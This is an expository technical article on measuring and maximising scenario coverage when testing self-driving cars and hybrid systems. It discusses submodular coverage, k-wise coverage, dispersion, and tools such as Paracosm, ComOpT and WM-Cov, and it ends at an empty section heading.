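# Scenario coverage as an objective to maximise when testing autonomous systems

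## Scenario spaces, coverage functions and search-based testing

An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, can meet far more situations than anyone can test. Scenario coverage is the share of those situations, usually given as a percentage, in which a set of tests has exercised the system under test (the vehicle, controller or program being checked). Engineers can compute coverage after testing to judge whether they have done enough, or they can treat it as an objective and choose the tests that maximise it. When they use it as an objective, the exact definition of coverage determines which tests they run.

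Distance driven is an older measure of testing than scenario coverage. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a review of the measures that engineers apply to driving scenarios, says that gathering statistical evidence of safety from road driving alone would take billions of kilometres. Simulated distance costs less, and manufacturers often cite it, but *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a count of miles doesn't show which situations those miles contained. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) calls the number of scenarios a car may encounter "virtually infinite", so every test campaign can cover only a selection of them, and testers need a reason for the selection they make.

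### A pedestrian crossing as a scenario space

Much of the vocabulary comes from car testing. A scene is a snapshot of the road and everyone on it at one moment, and a scenario is the development from scene to scene over time. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) describes scenarios at three levels of detail.

A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as a car approaching at 50 km/h as a pedestrian steps off the kerb to cross in front of it. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and their ranges. In this example, the pedestrian walks at a speed $v$ between 0.5 and 2 m/s, and the car is at a distance $d$ between 10 and 60 m when the pedestrian leaves the kerb. The ranges may have probability distributions, and conditions may relate parameters to each other (an overtaking vehicle, for instance,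 has to be faster than the one it overtakes). A concrete scenario fixes every parameter, say $v = 1.5$ m/s and $d = 28$ m, and is the only kind of scenario that can run as a test.

Those two values make a difficult test. If the pedestrian has 3 m to walk before reaching the car's path, the walk takes 2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels just under 28 m, so the two arrive together unless the car brakes. If the car started 60 m away, the pedestrian would get across in time, and if it started 10 m away, it would pass first. The dangerous concrete scenarios therefore form a band across the rectangle of possible $(v, d)$ pairs, with greater distances for slower walkers. Any part of the band where the car brakes too late is its failure region.

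The whole rectangle is the scenario space, the set of all concrete scenarios under consideration. It contains infinitely many points, so testers often divide it into cells. Ten intervals per parameter give 100 cells, each 0.15 m/s wide and 5 m deep. Ten parameters with ten intervals each would give ten billion cells. Which scenarios belong in the space depends on the operational design domain, which is the set of road types, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system should work. Zhang and colleagues describe restricting this domain as the usual way to limit the number of situations.

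A concrete scenario doesn't define what counts as passing. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a scenario together with pass/fail criteria, and the rule that applies those criteria is the test oracle. For the crossing, the oracle might fail the car if it comes within half a metre of the pedestrian while moving. An oracle that checks only for collisions can be too narrow. It would pass a simulated run in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) in which a simple driving policy avoided a crash with a crossing vehicle but braked early and oscillated, although the other vehicle was still at a sufficient distance.

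### Searching for one scenario and choosing a set

Pass or fail is a poor guide for a search, since most tests pass and all passes look alike. A fitness function gives each test a number that shows how promising it is. For the crossing, a natural choice is the smallest gap between car and pedestrian during the run: 3 m is uninteresting, 0.6 m is close to a failure. Search-based testing uses an optimisation algorithm to find

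$$x^* = \arg\min_{x \in X} f(x),$$

where $X$ is the scenario space and $f(x)$ the fitness of the concrete scenario $x$. (If larger values are worse for the car, the search maximises instead.) The algorithm runs a few scenarios, computes their fitness, alters the most promising ones, runs the altered versions, and goes on until the test budget, the number of tests or hours of computing available, runs out. *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features* (2022) lists time to collision and execution time among the quantities that have guided such searches. A search can also follow several fitness functions at once and keep every test that no other test beats on all of them, which is Pareto optimisation.

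Even one step of this can help. Parashar and Fan had a language model write 20 scenarios from US crash records, and four of them produced a collision straight away. A second model then adjusted each of the other 16 once, using the minimum gap as a guide. The gap shrank in 14 of them and more than doubled in one of the other two.

Maximising coverage is a different problem. The unknown is now a whole set of tests $T$, and the objective is a coverage function $C$ that assigns one number to the set:

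$$T^* = \arg\max_{T \subseteq X,\ |T| \le B} C(T),$$

with $B$ the number of tests the budget allows. Suppose a search has found that $v = 1.5$ and $d = 28$ leave a gap of 0.2 m. A second test at $v = 1.51$ and $d = 28$ will probably score about as well, and $f$ gives no reason to avoid it, because $f$ looks at one test at a time. Its contribution to coverage is zero if the first test already sits in the same cell. Under $C$ a test has no value of its own, only a value given the tests chosen before it.

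Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, built a test generator on this rule. They described each simulated road map by three distances, such as the one from the car's start to its target, and divided each distance into six levels, giving 216 cells. Their program generated maps at random and ran a map only if its cell was still empty. After 20,000 candidate maps, it had filled around 80% of the cells. They also seeded faults into the car's software and compared this generator with one that ran every random map it made, using the same computing effort. The two found faults about equally well, with the coverage-based generator doing very slightly better. This is a weak result for coverage, but the set-up put coverage at a disadvantage. The seven faults in the comparison were relatively easy to trigger, and random testing finds such faults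 anyway. Hawkins and Alexander had also chosen the three distances mostly because they were easy to conceive and implement.

Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) argue in *Situation coverage* that a search for difficult situations needs a measure of difficulty, and testers don't always know which situations are difficult for their system. If they had a perfect measure, they would already know nearly where all the bugs are. Covering diverse situations is a hedge against that ignorance. Alexander et al. concede that unlimited diversity would take unlimited effort, so the choice of what to diversify needs its own justification.

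### Diminishing returns and the greedy guarantee

The simplest coverage functions count cells. Each test covers some cells, perhaps several in one run, and $C(T)$ is the number of cells in the union. Functions of this kind have a property called submodularity, or diminishing returns: for any set $S$ contained in a larger set $S'$, and any test $t$ in neither,

$$C(S \cup \{t\}) - C(S) \ \ge\ C(S' \cup \{t\}) - C(S').$$

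A test adds at least as much coverage to a set of tests as it would to a larger set containing them, because the larger set already covers every cell that the smaller one does. *Submodular Functions* (2009) notes that this still holds when some cells count more than others. Coverage is also monotone, meaning an extra test never lowers it.

Finding the best set of $B$ tests is computationally hard in general. The standard approximation is the greedy algorithm, which starts with no tests and repeatedly adds the test that covers the most cells not yet covered.

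| Test | Cells it covers | New cells if chosen first | New cells after A | New cells after A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | – | – |
| B | 1, 2, 5 | 3 | 1 | – |
| C | 3, 4, 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The greedy algorithm picks A first because it covers the most cells, four. B and C cover three cells each, but A already covers two of B's and two of C's, so adding either one brings the total to only five. The best pair is B and C, which don't overlap and together cover all six cells.

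Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that for any monotone submodular function that is zero on the empty set, greedy selection reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the best value possible with the same number of tests, $B$. Adding all $B$ tests of the best set to the current greedy set would close the whole remaining gap to the optimum. By diminishing returns, their separate gains sum to at least that gap, so at least one of these tests would close $1/B$ of it or more alone. Greedy selection adds the test with the largest gain, so it does at least as well. Each step therefore leaves at most $1 - 1/B$ of the gap, and $B$ steps leave at most $(1 - 1/B)^B$ of the initial gap, a fraction that is always below $1/e$. With two tests, this fraction is a quarter, so greedy selection in the example had to reach at least three quarters of 6 cells, or 4.5, which in whole cells means 5.

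No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better fraction for every such problem unless P = NP, as *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains. The guarantee is often better for a particular set of candidates. If every test kept at least half its value however many others came first, it would rise to about 79%, and if tests never overlapped, greedy would find the optimum. Testers can also check afterwards how far they might be from the optimum by adding the $B$ largest remaining gains to the coverage they have reached. The optimum cannot exceed that sum. After tests A and B, the only gain left is C's single cell, so no pair can cover more than 5 + 1 = 6.

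The tester can also fix the coverage and look for the smallest set of tests that attains it. Software engineers have long used the greedy rule this way to shrink large test suites, as *Substate Profiling for Effective Test Suite Reduction* (2018) describes. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies it to cars, with a minimum number of tests per cell, tests at the edges of each parameter interval, and combinations of two or three influential factors. In the example above, the greedy rule would select all three tests to cover six cells that two tests can cover.

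All of this assumes that the tester knows what each candidate test covers before choosing it. That is true for a grid over $v$ and $d$, because a test's parameters determine its cell. If the cells instead describe what happened during the test, such as how hard the car braked and how close it came to hitting something, the coverage function is still submodular, but the tester has to run the candidates to compute the gains that the greedy algorithm compares. Running them all would use up the test runs that selection was meant to save.

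Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extended the guarantee to tests whose results appear only after selection. The tester must know the probability distribution over possible results. At each step, greedy picks the test with the largest expected gain given the results so far. If each test's expected gain never grows as results come in (the adaptive form of diminishing returns), greedy again achieves at least $1 - 1/e$ of what the best strategy achieves, on average over the distribution. If the tester misjudges the gains by up to a factor $\alpha$, the guaranteed fraction falls to $1 - e^{-1/\alpha}$, or 39% for a factor of two.

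Neither condition is guaranteed in testing. Engineers seldom have a trustworthy distribution over what an unfamiliar system will do. Expected gains can also grow. The log of one run may reveal a family of behaviour that nobody had thought to look for, and tests that had seemed worthless then become the best ones to run. Golovin and Krause proved that, under standard complexity assumptions, there are problems of this kind without adaptive submodularity that no efficient method can solve even approximately well.

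### Choices inside every coverage function

The 63% is a share of whatever $C$ counts, and people decide what that is, starting with the space to be covered. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reviewed 26 publications and found that 12 measured coverage of the system's written requirements, 8 coverage of a predefined list of scenarios, and 6 coverage of the situations the vehicle can face. Tests that cover one of these spaces can miss different situations from tests that cover another. Alexander and colleagues give the example of a robot whose software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather. Tests in all three would cover every condition the software treats differently, but the robot might still not handle snow sensibly.

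Dividing the space into cells adds the assumption that the system behaves the same way, or at least fails the same way, throughout a cell. The same authors call this the uniformity hypothesis. One passed test at 1.5 m/s and 28 m then counts as a pass for every pair of values in that cell. If the car's failure region is narrower than the cell, this inference is wrong, and the coverage figure does not show the error.

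Testers also have to decide when a cell counts as covered. Alexander and colleagues work with a simulated car, fifteen shapes of road junction and four types of road user, including a heavy lorry. Before a run, a tester can establish only that the map contains a T-junction and a lorry. During the run, a program can check whether the car met the lorry at the junction and had to react to it. The second standard is stricter and more informative, but it is hard to write a detector for "had to react".

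The difference grows when a learned model generates the test world. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies simulators that create driving scenes from a text prompt and respond to the car as it drives. A prompt for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night may produce a daytime scene with no pedestrian. The paper therefore counts separately the conditions requested, those that occurred, and those that occurred in plausible runs that did not duplicate an earlier one. Coverage computed from the requests would have counted all 360 in the main experiment, although only 304 fully produced the requested conditions and the other 56 did so in part.

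The tester also chooses the total against which coverage is measured. With fifteen junction shapes and four road users, a tester can require the car to meet each shape and each user at least once, which gives 15 + 4 = 19 cases, or to meet each user at each shape, which gives 15 × 4 = 60. This choice can change the result considerably. Parashar and Fan's categories allowed 25 combinations of road type, vehicle movements and roadworks, but only 14 occurred in the crash records they used. The 20 clusters from which they generated tests included 11 combinations, which is 79% of those on record but 44% of those allowed.

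Weights come next. Cui and colleagues combine two kinds of coverage:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(T) = \alpha \sum_d w_d\, \mathrm{Cov}_d(T) + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{pair}}(T).$$

Here $\mathrm{Cov}_d$ is the share of values covered in one dimension, such as type of interaction or level of risk, the weights $w_d$ sum to 1, $\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{pair}}$ is the share of pairs of values covered, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between single-value and pair coverage. Suppose there are two dimensions, rain or dry and day or night, and two tests, a rainy night and a dry day. The tests cover every value but only two of the four pairs, so single-value coverage is 100% and pair coverage is 50%. The overall score is between 50% and 100%, depending on $\alpha$. Other weightings are based on exposure, which is how often a scenario occurs in real use.

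Cui and colleagues select tests within a budget by maximising coverage plus the average risk and average realism of the chosen runs, minus their average artefact risk, which is the chance that a run shows a flaw in the simulator rather than in the car. Adding a test can lower an average, so this objective is no longer monotone and the greedy guarantee does not extend to it.

Coverage measures also differ in how much computing they need. Placing a test on a grid of input parameters takes almost none. Comparing the full trajectories of all road users takes much more, and can be done only after the simulation has run. Generating a test for a given cell can be harder still. Hawkins and Alexander found it very difficult to write a program that would build a map for a chosen cell, so theirs made thousands of random maps and discarded most of them.

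### Conditions for a usable measure

Alexander and colleagues require that testers can calculate coverage as a percentage for a given system and set of tests, and that they can reach 100% under realistic conditions. The fifteen junction shapes meet both requirements. The share of a system's faults that the tests have triggered doesn't meet the first, because nobody knows the total number of faults. "All possible road maps" doesn't meet the second, because even a simplified map with a limited number of junctions has far too many versions to cover.

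De Gelder and colleagues used the two conditions to sort the coverage measures that ten studies had proposed.

| What the measure counts | A percentage? | 100% achievable? |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in the estimated distribution of scenario parameters | No, it has no upper limit | – |
| How much new recordings still change that distribution, and the number of distinct manoeuvre sequences | No | – |
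| Volume around the recorded parameter values, as a share of an extrapolated total | Yes | No, only with infinite data |
| Predefined states reached during testing | Yes | Yes |
| Predefined regions reached by a robot | Yes | Yes |
| Scenes from a numbered list | Yes | Yes |
| Parameter values within the logical scenarios of the operational design domain, one parameter at a time | Yes | Yes |
| Tags for relevant conditions, and the moments and road users in a data set that its scenarios include | Yes | Yes |
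| Neurons activated in the car's neural network | Yes | Yes |
| Parameters of the car's decision rules that affect the outcome of some test | Yes | Yes |

Seven of the ten meet both conditions. The first two have no upper limit, so in practice they give no obvious point at which to stop testing.

Weak measures can also pass, however. "The car has met at least one pedestrian" would, and so does a count of activated neurons, which need not correspond to anything on the road. Alexander and colleagues say that a measure used to support a safety argument also needs a theory of why its cells are the right ones, and experiments that could expose its limits. They acknowledge that a tester could tick all sixty of their own boxes and still miss a fault. For example, a car might misjudge how slowly a bicycle clears a junction, but the fault would appear only if both came from particular directions at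 particular speeds, and the tester might never run that case. Programs that generate tests purely to satisfy a criterion also tend to satisfy it in the easiest way. Alexander and colleagues think coverage may be most valuable as a check on tests produced by other means, a more modest role than being the objective.

Nobody has settled on a definition since. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of research for the car industry, included a single study on the completeness of tests for end-to-end driving systems, and lists among the open challenges defining coverage targets and assessing what coverage is achievable. The practitioners in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study across several companies, reported no established method for telling when coverage is sufficient. Parashar and Fan name the lack of a unified definition as a limitation of their work. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*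 states that no meaningful criteria exist for choosing an autonomous vehicle's tests.

In response, Cui and colleagues report eight quantities for each campaign instead of a single figure, including the share of requested conditions that occurred, the number of valid failures and the number of distinct ways of failing. Testing may stop when recent runs have added little coverage and few new kinds of failure, the estimated failure rate is precise enough, artefacts are rare and no required condition is still missing. The user sets the tolerances for added coverage, new kinds of failure and precision.

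## Paracosm: covering combinations of values and closing the largest gap

With a grid, the coverage percentage depends on the cell size the tester chooses. *Paracosm* (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2019) describes a framework for testing cars in simulation that needs no grid for continuous parameters. The tester writes a short program describing the road, the weather and the other road users, and leaves some values open as parameters. A parameter can be discrete, such as two, four or six lanes, or continuous, such as a light level between 0.2 and 1. The framework then picks values for the parameters and runs the tests. Its coverage measure has one part for the discrete parameters and another for the continuous ones.

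### Every combination of k values

Suppose each discrete parameter has two values, 0 and 1 (a parameter with four values takes two such digits). With $N$ digits there are $2^N$ possible tests, which is 1,024 for ten digits and over a billion for thirty. Majumdar and colleagues therefore ask for less: for any $k$ digits, every combination of their values has to appear in some test. Formally, a test set $A$ is $k$-wise covering if

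$$\forall \{i_1,\dots,i_k\} \subseteq \{1,\dots,N\},\ \forall v \in \{0,1\}^k,\ \exists t \in A:\ (t_{i_1},\dots,t_{i_k}) = v.$$

With $k = 1$, each value has to appear once. With $k = N$, the tester has to run everything.

One of their experiments shows how much single values can hide. They tested a neural network that marks which pixels of a camera image show road, and varied the number of lanes, the number of other cars and the lighting. The network had learned from images of a two-lane road at noon. Averaged over the two traffic levels, the share of other pixels that it mistook for road was:

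| | Noon | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 5.6% | 20.7% |
| Four lanes | 20.6% | 7.1% |

A tester who compared noon with evening would find averages of 13.1% and 13.9%, and comparing two lanes with four gives the same two numbers. The effect shows up only in pairs. (Each combination of lanes, cars and lighting had just 10 to 16 images, so the exact figures are rough.)

Random tests are a simple way to get $k$-wise coverage. According to Majumdar and colleagues,

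$$n = 2^k\,(k \log N - \log \delta)$$

random tests are $k$-wise covering with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For $k = 3$, $N = 10$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is $8 \times (6.91 + 4.61) = 92.1$, so 93 tests. A direct count confirms it. Ten digits contain 120 triples with eight patterns each, or 960 patterns. One random test shows a given pattern with probability 1/8, so 93 tests all miss it with probability $(7/8)^{93}$, about four in a million. Adding up this risk over all 960 patterns gives 0.4%, which is within the 1% allowed.

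The number of tests grows slowly with $N$ (a hundred digits need 148) but quickly with $k$. For ten digits and $k = 6$, the formula gives 1,179, which is more than the 1,024 possible tests.

A 3-wise covering set can still miss a failure that needs more than three conditions at once. Random tests will often catch a four-condition failure by luck. A set of 93 random tests has only a 0.25% chance of missing a given pattern of four values, but a 70% chance of missing a given pattern of eight.

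### The largest empty box

A continuous parameter has infinitely many values, so any finite set of tests covers 0% of them. Majumdar and colleagues instead measure what the tests leave out. They rescale every range to run from 0 to 1 and define the dispersion of a test set as the volume of the largest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains no test:

$$\mathrm{disp}(A) = \sup\{\mathrm{vol}(B) : B \subseteq [0,1]^N \text{ is such a box},\ A \cap B = \emptyset\}.$$

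Here $N$ is the number of continuous parameters, and lower dispersion means better coverage. Dispersion figures from different papers may not be comparable, because the word has a second meaning in mathematics. Ullrich (2015) notes in *A lower bound for the dispersion on the torus* that Hlawka introduced dispersion as the radius of the largest empty ball.

Adding a test never increases dispersion, but dispersion lacks the diminishing returns that cell counts have. If one parameter ranges from 0 to 1 and the only test is at 0.5, the largest gap is 0.5. Adding a test at 0.25 leaves it at 0.5, because the right half is still empty. If there is already a test at 0.75 as well, adding the same test at 0.25 cuts the largest gap to 0.25. The test reduces the largest gap more when added to the larger set, so the 63% guarantee for greedy selection doesn't apply to dispersion.

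The dispersion of $n$ tests is at least $1/(n+1)$, because cutting the space into $n + 1$ equal slices always leaves at least one slice without a test. Aistleitner, Hinrichs and Rudolf (2015), in *On the size of the largest empty box amidst a point set*, proved that the lowest dispersion $n$ tests can achieve also rises, at least slowly, with the number of parameters.

Majumdar and colleagues call a test set $(k, \varepsilon)$-covering if its discrete parts are $k$-wise covering and its continuous parts have dispersion of at most $\varepsilon$. Read literally, the second condition applies separately to each combination of discrete values, but their results must pool all the tests. In an experiment on following another car, they ran 100 tests with three continuous parameters, two numbers of lanes and four colours for the car in front, and report $\varepsilon = 0.043$. At least one of the eight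 discrete combinations therefore had 12 tests or fewer, and 12 tests leave an empty box with a volume of at least 1/13, or 0.077. The pooled figure can be low even if the tests for one combination, such as a yellow car on a four-lane road, leave a large gap.

### Halton sequences and the rate for random tests

The framework keeps dispersion low by picking continuous values from a Halton sequence, which spreads points evenly by a fixed rule. For the first parameter, it writes the test's number in binary and puts the digits in reverse order after the point. Tests 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 10, 11 and 100 in binary, which become 0.1, 0.01, 0.11 and 0.001, or 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8. The second parameter uses base 3 in the same way, giving 1/3, 2/3, 1/9 and 4/9. The points fill the space evenly only if no two bases share a factor, as *From van der Corput to modern constructions of sequences* (2015) explains,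 so testers usually use the primes in order.

Majumdar and colleagues write that Halton tests have dispersion of order $1/n$, while that of random tests is of order $\sqrt{\log\log n / n}$. The second rate is far too pessimistic. Hinrichs, Krieg and colleagues (2019), in *Expected dispersion of uniformly distributed points*, proved that for $n$ random points and $d$ parameters, with $n > d$,

$$\max\left\{\frac{\log n}{9n},\ \frac{d}{2en}\right\} \le \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{disp}] \le \frac{9d}{n}\log\frac{en}{d}.$$

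With the number of parameters fixed, the largest gap left by random tests is therefore of order $\log n / n$, larger than the gap left by Halton tests by only a logarithmic factor. The rate in *Paracosm* looks like the one that *On some questions of V.I. Arnold* (2014) gives for star discrepancy, a different measure of evenness.

Measurements in the appendix of *Paracosm* don't fit the paper's rate either. They come from a simulated pedestrian crossing with two parameters:

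| Tests | Random: dispersion | Random: failures | Halton: dispersion | Halton: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.200 | 6% | 0.083 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.105 | 6% | 0.041 | 8% |
| 200 | 0.051 | 7% | 0.029 | 8% |
| 400 | 0.025 | 8.75% | 0.011 | 8.25% |

The dispersion of the random sets fell by a factor of eight as the number of tests increased from 50 to 400. It would have fallen by a factor of about 2.5 at the published rate, and about 5 at a rate of $\log n / n$.

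### The jaywalking experiment

The main version of this experiment used narrower ranges. A pedestrian crossed at 2 to 10 m/s, starting when the car was 30 to 60 m away, and a test failed if the car and pedestrian collided. The car's controller was a neural network that had learned from 403 samples of manual driving, in which pedestrians always walked at 1 m/s. Every pedestrian in the tests moved at least twice that fast, and the fastest ran at about the speed of an Olympic sprinter, so good coverage of these ranges is little evidence of how the car behaves around ordinary walkers.

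Each strategy ran 100 tests, and two strategies used only random or Halton tests. The others ran 85 such tests, picked the five with the highest scores, and altered each three times by simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes and mostly keeps those that raise the score. The score was either the car's speed at the collision or how close a passing test came to failing.

| Strategy | Failures | Fastest collision | Dispersion |
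|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7% | 10.5 m/s | 0.092 |
| Halton | 10% | 11.3 m/s | 0.041 |
| Random, then search for faster collisions | 13% | 11.1 m/s | 0.109 |
| Halton, then search for faster collisions | 20% | 11.9 m/s | 0.043 |
| Random, then search near almost-failures | 13% | 10.5 m/s | 0.126 |
| Halton, then search near almost-failures | 13% | 11.4 m/s | 0.043 |

The difference between 7 and 10 failures is too small to mean much, because 7 failures in 100 random tests are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 14%. In the appendix, random tests found slightly more failures than Halton tests at 400 tests, although their dispersion was more than twice as high. This is expected, because if both methods spread tests evenly, the share of tests that fail approaches the share of the space that the failure region fills, which doesn't depend on dispersion.

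The jump to 20% is bigger, but many of the extra failures are probably variants of known ones. The 85 Halton tests probably contained no more than the 10 failures that all 100 produced, in which case at least 10 of the 15 search runs failed. As Majumdar and colleagues point out, those runs started from tests that had already failed. The search found faster collisions, as intended, and barely reduced coverage, because 85 Halton tests cover two parameters about as well as 100.

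Low dispersion guarantees that at least one test lands in any failure region containing a box larger than the dispersion. With two parameters and 100 tests, this is a small advantage over random testing. Halton tests with a dispersion of 0.041 are certain to hit a box that fills 5% of the space, while 100 random tests hit it with probability 99.4%. If the box fills only 1%, the Halton tests are not guaranteed to hit it, and the random tests hit it with probability 63%.

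The guarantee also depends on the shape of the region. The dangerous crossings described earlier form a slanted band, and a diagonal band can fill 36% of a square without containing any axis-parallel box larger than 4% of its area. A dispersion of 0.041 alone therefore does not show that any test landed in such a band.

### More parameters

The table shows how both kinds of coverage change as parameters are added, assuming ten intervals per parameter. Its last column is a bound that Dumitrescu and Jiang (2009) proved in *On the largest empty axis-parallel box amidst n points* for a close relative of the Halton sequence.

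| Parameters | Single intervals | Pairs of intervals | Full combinations | Bound on dispersion with $n$ tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 4 / $n$ |
| 5 | 50 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 3,360 / $n$ |
| 10 | 100 | 4,500 | 10 billion | 114 billion / $n$ |

With ten parameters, covering every pair of values is still manageable, but covering every full combination is not. The bound on the dispersion of Halton tests is also useless, since it stays above 1, the volume of the entire space, until the tester has run 114 billion tests. Random tests have a much better bound, by Hinrichs and colleagues, which puts their expected dispersion below 0.1 after about 6,800 tests. Halton tests may do far better in practice than their bound, but the order-$1/n$ rate is no reason to prefer them with ten parameters and a realistic budget.

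A low dispersion is also less useful when there are more parameters. With two parameters, an empty square of volume 0.04 spans 20% of each range. With ten, an empty cube of the same volume spans 72% of each range. A failure region that takes up half of each of the ten ranges would have a volume of about 0.001, so a test set with a dispersion of 0.04 could miss it completely. Dispersion also gets harder to measure, because finding the largest empty box is NP-hard when the number of parameters can grow.

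### ComOpT: pairs first, then a search inside each combination

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *ComOpT*, apply $k$-wise coverage to whole traffic situations. They argue that a tool like Paracosm can't easily support coverage claims about an operational design domain such as a city, because the user specifies each scene by hand. Their tool, ComOpT, starts from categories and searches the city's map for places that match.

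Their small example has three kinds of weather, two kinds of road (straight or T-junction) and three actions by the car (drive straight, turn left, make a U-turn). This gives 21 pairs of values. A car can't turn left on a straight road, so Li and colleagues remove that pair, leaving 20. Each test covers three pairs. After a first test on a straight road in sunshine with the car driving straight, an optimisation program selects a U-turn at a T-junction in the rain, which covers three new pairs. Nine well-chosen tests can cover all 20 pairs, while testing every feasible combination would take 15. The method selects tests greedily to maximise a count of covered cells, so the 63% guarantee does hold here.

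ComOpT then makes each combination concrete by choosing a location, placing the other road users and drawing values such as cloud cover from set ranges. If the run shows no problem, the tool tries to create one. It picks a point on the path the car took and adds a vehicle that should reach that point slightly before the car. It adjusts the vehicle's starting distance from run to run, but adds no more vehicles than the original combination allows, so the search stays within the combination chosen for coverage. The tool also skips variations in which the car repeats a sequence of manoeuvres already explored.

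Li and colleagues tested Apollo 6.0, Baidu's open-source driving software, on a simulated part of San Francisco. They took the first 15 combinations and made three concrete scenarios from each.

| Scenarios | Number | With any problem | With a collision or near-collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for coverage | 45 | 39 | 5 (11%) |
| Altered by the search | 273 | 243 | 130 (48%) |

Coverage alone found many cases of harsh braking and missed turns but few dangerous situations, which the search made far more common. Many of the 130 are variations on the same scenario rather than separate faults, and the collisions between vehicles were all from behind or from the side. The experiment can't show whether pair coverage chose good starting points, because Li and colleagues didn't compare it with 15 random combinations. Since 39 of the 45 scenarios showed some problem, almost any choice would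 have found many problems.

### Who sets the weights

Later measures compress coverage into one weighted score. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, define a Scenario Coverage Index,

$$\mathrm{SCI} = \sum_j w_j\, \frac{\text{intervals of parameter } j \text{ tested}}{\text{intervals of parameter } j}, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1,$$

with five parameters: the car's speed, the speed of the pedestrian or cyclist, the approach angle, the distance and the time of appearance. These have 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 intervals. A language model wrote the simulation code from descriptions of hazards, and the resulting 1,024 runs scored 1.0, against 0.68 for scenarios that experts wrote by hand and 0.82 for scenarios from fixed templates.

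The index counts each parameter alone, so nine tests are enough for a perfect score, even though they would cover at most 90 of the 485 pairs of intervals. The 1,024 runs covered at most 7% of the 15,120 full combinations. Chandra Shekar and Arab partly make up for this by also reporting how many of the high-risk combinations, such as a fast car with little time to react, were tested. The runs covered 87% of these, despite having a perfect index.

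Chandra Shekar and Arab say that the weights should reflect each parameter's importance for collisions, but they give all five the same weight, 0.2. The choice of weights doesn't affect a score of 1.0, but below that it can reverse a ranking. Suppose two test sets both cover the first speed, the second speed and the distance completely. Set A covers all six times of appearance but only four of the eight angles, and set B covers three times and seven angles. With equal weights, A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.875. If the angle's weight rises to 0.3 and the time's falls to 0.1, A scores 0.85 and B scores 0.91. Chandra Shekar and Arab found that small crossing angles often led to near-collisions, which would support the second set of weights, but they learned this from the same tests that the weights were meant to help score.

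Cui and colleagues let the user choose the weights in WM-Cov as well. WM-Cov also checks whether an apparent failure is a simulator artefact, such as an emergency stop where the map is broken. They applied it to 1,219 recorded simulator events, of which 230 were valid failures and 690 were artefacts, and compared ways of selecting 100 of the events.

| Selection by | Coverage | Valid failures | Artefacts | Mean risk |
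|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.236 | 15 | 55 | 0.776 |
| Coverage only | 0.243 | 17 | 58 | 0.774 |
| Risk only | 0.092 | 100 | 0 | 0.960 |
| WM-Cov's combined score | 0.229 | 99 | 0 | 0.958 |

Selecting for coverage alone found about as many valid failures as random selection. In a second pool, which Cui and colleagues built themselves, it found fewer valid failures than random selection (47 against 71) but more kinds of failure (six against five). The combined score did well in both pools, but it chose among finished runs whose risk and validity were already known. A tester in the middle of a campaign doesn't have that information, so the results show how to pick evidence from a pool, not how to find failures with fewer runs.

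Which set ranks higher again depends on the weights. If a user ranks the sets in the table by coverage plus $\lambda$ times mean risk, the coverage-only set ranks above the risk-only set only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.81. Cui and colleagues tried 16 settings on the second pool, varying how strongly the selection favoured coverage and penalised artefacts, and got the same coverage and 76 or 77 valid failures every time. They did not vary the weights inside the coverage score.

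The validity check depends on judgement too. When Cui and colleagues checked the labels of 141 runs, the two rounds of labelling matched exactly in only 41% of cases. The labels agreed completely on which runs were artefacts and differed mainly on which failures were duplicates. Since duplicates don't count towards valid coverage, two testers with the same runs and weights could report different scores.

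## Hybrid control systems: covering the states a system can reach

A hybrid system combines continuous motion with switches between discrete modes. In a car with an automatic gearbox, for example, speed changes smoothly while the gearbox switches between four gears. A test is an input signal, such as a new throttle and brake position every five seconds during a 30-second drive. It produces a path through the car's states, which are combinations of vehicle speed, engine speed and gear. *Paracosm* spreads tests evenly over the inputs, but this can leave many reachable states unvisited.

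A point moving along a line shows why. Suppose each test sets a velocity between −1 and 1 for every second of a 30-second run. The point can end anywhere from −30 to 30. With random velocities, the end position has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{30/3} \approx 3.2$, so about 99.8% of tests end in the middle third of that range. A Halton sequence, which spreads tests evenly over the space of inputs, wouldn't help because it includes the same tiny share of extreme signals. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (Ernst and Fejlek, 2024) used a system of this kind as a benchmark. In ten campaigns of 20,000 random tests each, none of the tests took the point as far as 25.

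Code coverage, a common measure in software testing, records which lines of the control program the tests have run. It isn't enough for hybrid systems, because much of their behaviour comes from differential equations rather than branches in the code. Sheikhi, Kim and colleagues (2022) warn that test generators guided by code coverage can give disappointing results on systems with continuous states.

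### Star discrepancy

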